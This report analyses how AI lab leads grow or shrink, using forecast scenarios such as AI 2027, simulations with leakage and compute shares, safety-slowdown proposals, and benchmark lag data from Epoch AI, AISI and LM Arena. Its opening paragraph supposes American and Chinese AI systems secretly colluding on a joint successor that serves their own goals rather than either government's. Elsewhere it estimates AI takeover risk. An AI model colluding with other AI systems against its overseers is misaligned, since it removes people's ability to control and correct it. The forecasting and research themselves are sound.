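If the committee carries on, China offers large concessions for a pause in November, and the United States refuses because it is winning. But OpenBrain's lead never gives it dominance over China. Both countries build up new weapons through 2028, and the American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree on a joint successor that serves their own goals rather than either government's. In this branch, a rival three months behind still has bargaining power.

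If the committee slows down, OpenBrain replaces an AI that speeds up research 70 times with a more transparent one that speeds it up 20 times. Its two-month lead is gone by December. Meanwhile, the American government has OpenBrain buy most of the compute of five trailing American companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By the polling rule above, DeepCent would then work at 53% of OpenBrain's speed at the same level. Starting from a tie, DeepCent would be almost three months behind after half a year.

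Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* that most of the team expected slower progress than the story describes. He suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast case.

### Giving the simulated leader a rival

The forecast can be extended to a second lab. Suppose a follower is two months behind when the leader gets its superhuman coder, uses its own AI and learns nothing from leaks. If it works at a fraction $k$ of the speed the leader had at the same level, the lead after $T$ months is

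$$\tau = 2+(1-k)\,T.$$

The table uses the polling rule to set $k$ and the formula above for the leader's timetable.

| Follower's compute | $k$ | Lead at superhuman AI researcher | Lead at superintelligent AI researcher | Lead at superintelligence | Time people would need to cover the final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 1 | 2.0 months | 2.0 months | 2.0 months | 97 years |
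| Half | 0.76 | 3.2 months | 4.0 months | 4.5 months | 112 years |
| One fifth | 0.53 | 4.3 months | 5.9 months | 6.9 months | 116 years |

A follower with the same compute loses no time but still ends up about a century of human research behind, because the leader does 95 years of that research in its last two months. Having fewer chips widens this gap by only a fifth. Measured by how much research an AI can do, with $r$ at 4 throughout, the three final gaps are about 250-fold, 3,000-fold and 9,400-fold, so the follower's chips matter far more on that measure.

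The leader's timetable affects the lead time only if the labs' speeds differ. A follower with half the leader's compute falls 0.9 months further behind while the leader advances from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one. If that advance took the leader 11 months, as it would at the lower $r$ of 2.3, the follower would fall 2.7 months further behind.

### Spending a lead on safety

In its 2026 post, the AI Futures Project considers what the United States could do with its lead if it slowed its own labs and China didn't follow. The group supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. It says it is highly uncertain about this speed and gives the number only to make the example concrete.

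The group puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American labs discovered. Gan used these two estimates to work out how much of a follower's progress comes from leakage.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, a two-month lead disappears in about two months. By then, the American government has caught the last spy and made OpenBrain tighten its security, so DeepCent already depends on its own work and loses little when OpenBrain stops.

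The group therefore thinks that slowing down without China's cooperation could gain at most a year or so. It estimates that the United States could reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while staying ahead, and translates this into a takeover risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, the total risk at that limit would be 42%. If the labs used a full extra year of lead, the takeoff would last 30 months, and the limit would have to be below 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%.

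Slowing down could even lengthen the lead if theft is the main threat. Suppose a lab six months ahead races to a superhuman AI and spies copy it a week later, cutting the lead to a week. If the lab instead spends four months improving its security while its rival catches up, and the theft then fails, it keeps a two-month lead. The group doesn't quantify this argument, which holds only if the lab can secure itself against a national intelligence service in the time available.

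### If labs could use only older models for research

One of the group's proposals would bar labs from using an AI for research until nine months after it finished training. The leader could still train better models, but they wouldn't help with its research straight away.

The one-lab equation shows the effect. With $r$ at 1, a lab that normally progresses at pace $g_0$ settles at a slower pace $g$, given by

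$$g = g_0\,e^{-\lambda g D},$$

where $D$ is the required age of the model. The exponent $\lambda gD$ reflects how much worse the older AI is. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $D$ at nine months:

| Normal doubling time | Doubling time under the rule | Pace compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 78% |
| 3 months | 5.8 months | 52% |
| 1 month | 3.2 months | 31% |

The rule barely affects a lab that is progressing slowly, but it cuts the pace of a very fast one by more than two thirds. The group lists this as an advantage, since the rule has the most effect when a takeoff is fast and therefore riskier. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate also have less reason to object to the rule.

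A foreign rival not bound by the rule could use its newest AI for research. If the rival were six months behind, that AI would be as good as the leader's was six months ago, which is still better than any the leader could use for research under the rule. With equal compute, a three-month doubling time and no leaks, the rival would catch up after about 11 months. With half the leader's compute, it would take about 22 months, so having twice the rival's compute roughly doubles how long the leader can follow the rule before losing its lead.

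The group expects that labs would release models to the public before using them for research, reversing the usual order. A rival that could buy or distil a newly released American model might then do research with better AI than the company that made it. A government that adopted the rule would therefore have reason to restrict foreign access to new models as well. But the rule also slows American progress, which leaves the rival with less to copy.

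### The simulations side by side

The table includes the written scenario because it is the most detailed account of a trailing developer.

| Simulation or scenario | Returns | Follower's research speed-up | Leakage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | $r$ about 4 | No follower | None | Superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year |
| The same, with an added follower that has half the compute | $r$ about 4 | From its own AI | None | Lead grows from 2 months to 4.5 |
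| *AI 2027*, race ending | From the same forecast | From its own AI, 10 against the leader's 25 in August 2027 | Stolen model, then secrets until August 2027 | Lead of 6 months falls to 2, then rises to 3 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | From the same forecast | From its own AI, while the leader's falls from 70 to 20 | The same thefts | Lead gone by December 2027 |
| Gan, full-speed race | High enough for progress to accelerate | From its own AI | 10.6% of the gap a month | Lead falls from 6 months to 4.9; gap grows elevenfold |
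| Burtsev, three secretive labs | Leader at the threshold, rivals below it | From its own AI, weaker than the leader's | Little | Labs gradually diverge |
| Sytsma, two blocs | Technology gap shrinks by up to 30% a year or grows by up to 50% | Not separate | Included in the feedback rate | About half of runs reach a hundredfold income gap |

The leader's acceleration has the most influence on the capability gap. In Gan's model, the gap grows elevenfold even though the follower's lag in time shrinks, and in Sytsma's runs a hundredfold gap is common when technology feedback is positive and rare otherwise. Acceleration has much less influence on lead time. In *AI 2027*, the largest changes in lead time come from a theft and the leader's decision to slow down, both of which are assumptions of the scenario. Information about a lab's security and its rivals' chips would be more useful for predicting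 how many months ahead it will be in 2028 than a better estimate of $r$.

### Objections and replies

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who defended GATE's emphasis on the wider economy, argue that $r$ is probably near or below 1 once a model counts the compute and data that experiments need. Software would then improve less than tenfold before the acceleration died out. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that most estimates of $r$ measure how much less compute new methods need to reach an old level of performance, and so miss abilities that old methods couldn't reach with any amount of compute. They suggest that a chess champion who studied for billions of years would still lose to the best programs. Their argument is a reason to raise the estimate of $r$, but it doesn't show that the right number is 4. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the gap created by a head start between otherwise equal labs would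 stay the same or close.

Others invoke Amdahl's law, which says that unautomated tasks limit how much research can speed up. If those tasks take 10% of researchers' time, the limit is tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AI could choose better experiments, so that each discovery needs fewer of them. This would avoid the limit only if AI judgement improves far beyond that of the best people. They infer such an improvement from how much human researchers differ. The dispute matters for the gap because a two-month lead equals 20 months of human research at a speed-up of 10, and 42 years at a speed-up of 250.

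Another objection is that compute drives AI progress much more than talent does. In reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the very high pay of top researchers and a survey of eight current or former employees of leading labs. The median answer was that a company whose staff were all as good as its best would progress about six times as fast as one whose staff were all average. If the objection is correct, the leader accelerates less, but a follower with fewer chips also loses more time.

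China's supply of chips is the most disputed input for the trailing developer. A critic in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of a Huawei computing system, complained that Dean's section on chip production almost entirely ignores China. The section does focus on the Taiwanese and Korean supply chain, but Dean accounts for Chinese production when he divides up the world's compute. A respondent from the *AI 2027* side replied that Huawei's system is about half as cost-efficient as what American companies can buy, and that those companies invest four to five times as much. The respondent also gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030.

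Later data suggest that Dean may have overestimated China's share of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Epoch AI leaves some chips out and counts only ownership, while Dean also counts foreign chips that Chinese developers use. If DeepCent had 5% of the world's compute and OpenBrain had 20%, the polling rule would put DeepCent at 58% of OpenBrain's speed at the same level, and DeepCent would fall behind by another 0.4 months every month instead of a quarter of a month.

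## Do the records of AI labs so far fit a compounding lead?

Simulations have to start from a guess about how far behind the trailing developer is. Outsiders can estimate that lag from public test scores, and developers have released enough models since 2023 to show whether it is changing. The theories in earlier sections predict different patterns in these records. Equations and worked numbers without a named source are this report's own.

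| Case | Follower's lag in months | Capability gap | First place among released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start only, progress accelerating | Constant | Grows | Can keep changing hands |
| Head start only, steady pace | Constant | Constant | Can keep changing hands |
| Head start only, progress slowing | Constant | Shrinks | Can keep changing hands |
| Leader has more compute, no leaks | Grows | Grows or levels off | Leader eventually keeps it |
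| Follower lives on leaks | Settles | Rises and falls with the leader's pace | Leader keeps it if it releases often |
| Dominance doctrine | Not specified | Grows ever faster | Whoever crosses the threshold keeps it |

Growing compute shortens the lag in the first three rows.

First place can change hands even if one lab is always ahead, because labs release models only every few months. Suppose the leader is $\tau$ months ahead and releases its best model every $P$ months. If the follower releases its own best model on a random date, it takes first place whenever the leader's newest public model is more than $\tau$ months old. The chance of that is

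$$1-\frac{\tau}{P}, \qquad \tau<P.$$

If the leader is one month ahead and each lab releases a model every four months, the follower takes first place with three quarters of its releases, even though its unreleased work never catches up with the leader's. Frequent changes in first place therefore suggest that any lead is short, but they don't rule out a lead.

### Months and points on Epoch's index

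The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that pace, a follower four months behind is $15\times\frac{4}{12}=5$ points behind. If both developers moved twice as fast, a four-month lag would be 10 points. The gap in points could compound in this way while the lag stayed constant, and a record kept only in months would not show it.

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Since January, the open models had trailed by four months on average, and by 8 points. These figures don't fit a pace of 15 points a year, because gaining 8 points at that pace would take 6.4 months.

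The mismatch comes mostly from a lenient test. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months, which corresponds to 7.5 points.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, put the lag at three months and the gap at 7 points. The change from 7 to 8 is weak evidence that the gap grew, because the newer figure has a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Even if the older figure were exact, the gap could have stayed the same or grown by more than half.

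In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, 6.5 points correspond to a factor of $e$ in effective compute. An 8-point gap therefore corresponds to a factor of about 3.4, from better software and more chips combined.

Individual models show how rough these lags are. The scores below come from Epoch AI's May 2026 data.

| Open model | Score | Closed model that had already reached that level | Lag |
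|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142.2 | o1, December 2024 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.1, April 7, 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |

The lag fell from eight months to five within two weeks only because both groups advance in jumps. Closed and open models each took about eleven months to get from the level in the first row to the level in the last. This fits a follower that repeats the leader's progress at the same speed, but it also fits a pure imitator trailing a leader that advances at a steady pace.

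The record counts against a simple version of the unequal-compute case. If open developers learned nothing from others and worked at half the closed developers' speed, they would fall behind by another half month every month. The midpoints of Epoch AI's two periods are about 21 months apart, so the lag should have grown by more than ten months, but it grew by only one. Taken at face value, that implies closed developers were only about 5% faster.

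Yet the difference in compute is large. Anthropic cites an outside projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so something must have offset their developers' shortage of chips. Anthropic attributes this to copying and the evasion of export controls. Growth in the developers' own compute could also help explain it, as could research that depends less on chips than the formal models assume.

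### Who holds first place?

GPT-4 had the top ECI score for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 successive leaders between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 stayed at the top longest, for 98 days.

A dominant leader should hold first place for longer over time, but leaders held it for shorter periods. However, Epoch AI counts changes between models rather than labs, so the count includes o1 taking the lead from o1-mini, another OpenAI model. It also includes any increase in score, however small. The 17 changes raised the top score from about 126 to 159, an average of roughly 2 points each, which is well within the uncertainty of a single score.

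Later in 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, putting Anthropic first for the first time since 2024. A one-point gap is too small to show which lab was ahead, but it suggests that neither had a large lead.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a commentary from the second quarter of 2026, called the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call" but said other developers would have a very hard time catching either. It put Chinese labs about eight months behind, partly because their models do better on benchmarks than in real use. It attributed the two companies' advantage to early success, which brought in investment, customers and staff. If that is right, a lead has already compounded to some extent, but through money and talent, since AI tools were until recently too weak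 to speed up research much.

### The lag in cyber tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of hacking ability rather than relying on scores that developers publish. Its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lag was longer on longer tasks. On 70 short exercises, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier when it was released.

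AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Trouble sustaining a plan would matter more for a research race, since much AI research consists of long projects.

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

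Newer estimates are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. It also gives about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. The lag may have lengthened since July, or the estimates may differ because they use different tests.

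### Do developers catch up where they are behind?

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines rankings from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The data run from March 2024 to September 2026 and cover 422 models and eight categories of question, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

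They first set out conditions under which competitors converge. With one follower and one category, the follower must close at least a fixed share of its gap in each period, and extra investment must eventually bring everyone almost no further improvement. In their model, a developer's ability depends on its accumulated investment, and there are no leaks and no AI doing research. A leader whose research kept accelerating would violate the second condition.

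Raman and colleagues then examined 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. They fitted

$$\Delta\theta_{ikt}=\eta_{ik}+\gamma_{kt}+b\,g_{ikt}+\text{error},$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is developer $i$'s improvement in category $k$, and $g$ is its gap to the best rival just before the release. The term $\eta$ removes each developer's usual performance in a category, and $\gamma$ removes whatever happened to everyone in that category in that quarter. The estimate of $b$ is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12. So if a developer is 10 points further behind than usual in mathematics, its next model tends to gain an extra 4.8 points there.

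Noise in the ratings could create such a pattern, since a score that is low by chance both widens the measured gap and leaves more room for recovery. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and a separate check on random halves of the votes found a false slope of only about 0.10.

A second regression asks where the catching up comes from. It predicts the new model's rating from the old model's rating and the best rival's:

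$$\theta^{\text{new}}=\text{fixed effects}+0.36\,\theta^{\text{old}}-0.08\,\theta^{\text{rival}}.$$

The rival's coefficient has a standard error of 0.12, so there is no evidence in the data that a stronger rival leads to a better next model. Developers seem to recover from their own weak spots whatever their rivals do.

Leakage should make the rival's coefficient positive. At Gan's diffusion rate of 10.6% a month, a follower that replaced its model every four months would close about 35% of the gap each time. That implies a coefficient of 0.35, which is well outside the estimate's margin of error. However, the regression also removes everything that all developers had in common in a given quarter. If one lab's discovery improved everyone's models in every category at once, the estimate would miss most of that effect. The result is therefore evidence against leaks confined to one skill, but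 much weaker evidence about leaks of general methods.

The slope of 0.48 is also weaker evidence of catching up than it looks. It compares each developer with its own average, so it can't show whether weak developers gain on strong ones. With only about nine replacements per developer, subtracting that average exaggerates how strongly developers recover from a poor result. The exaggeration is larger in smaller samples, which may help explain why the slope is 0.85 for 2026 alone.

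Overall, the rankings became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and its advantage over the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader, close enough to win at least 36% of votes against it, rose 2.4-fold. Some of this could be due to new developers entering the market. Voters may also fail to notice improvements once both answers are good, which would narrow the gaps in ratings, like a ceiling on test scores.

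The same study has evidence on the deployment loop, in which better models win most of the customers and those customers' data improve the models further. If this loop had been operating, use should have become more concentrated. Raman and colleagues measured concentration on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, by calculating how many equally large developers would produce the same concentration of use. That number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, which means use there became less concentrated. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may not be typical.

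### What the labs say about their own research

Labs should be the first to notice if AI is already speeding up research. But their figures on automation and productivity are self-reported, and none directly measures how fast a lab's software improves.

According to Chan and colleagues, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only broad supervision by August 2026. Even so, the public record could look almost unchanged. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest, in sequence, at their old speed, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The ECI frontier would then rise by about 20 points a year instead of 15, a difference of just over one point after three months. AI help with the remaining work could raise the speed further.

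If the pace of progress had risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported their productivity had, the frontier would rise by 60 points a year, which would be much easier to see. The top scores up to April 2026 rose far more slowly. OpenAI's best model went from 154.2 in December 2025 to 159.4 in April, or about 14 points a year. But those models came from research done some months earlier, before most of the reported rise in automation.

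### Why these records can't decide the matter

Public scores leave out models that labs keep for themselves, as Anthropic largely did with Mythos at first. A leader that held its models back for longer would appear to be losing ground while its actual lead grew.

Followers also withhold models. Anthropic observes that Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models proprietary, so the gap between open and closed models may become a poor measure of the gap between Chinese and American developers. Epoch AI adds that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that open developers do this more, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

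A lab's lead would also shrink if it paused work for safety reasons, whatever the returns to research were. An observer who ignored the pause could mistake the smaller lead for evidence of weak feedback.

Four measurements would separate the models much better than another ranking:

| Measurement | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Date when each lab first used a model of a given ability internally | Is the lead real, or a product of release dates? |
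| Monthly software gains on a fixed stock of chips, as AI does more of the research | Is $r$ above or below 1? |
| Time each lab takes to climb between the same two levels | Does the leader have only a head start, or is it also faster? |
| Follower's pace before and after it loses access to the leader's models or secrets | How much of its progress comes from the leader? |

The last measurement would test Gan's estimate that a follower gets 81% of its progress from leaks. The other measurements need only records labs could already keep, such as the date of a model's first internal use and its score on a private test that outsiders run on every lab's models.
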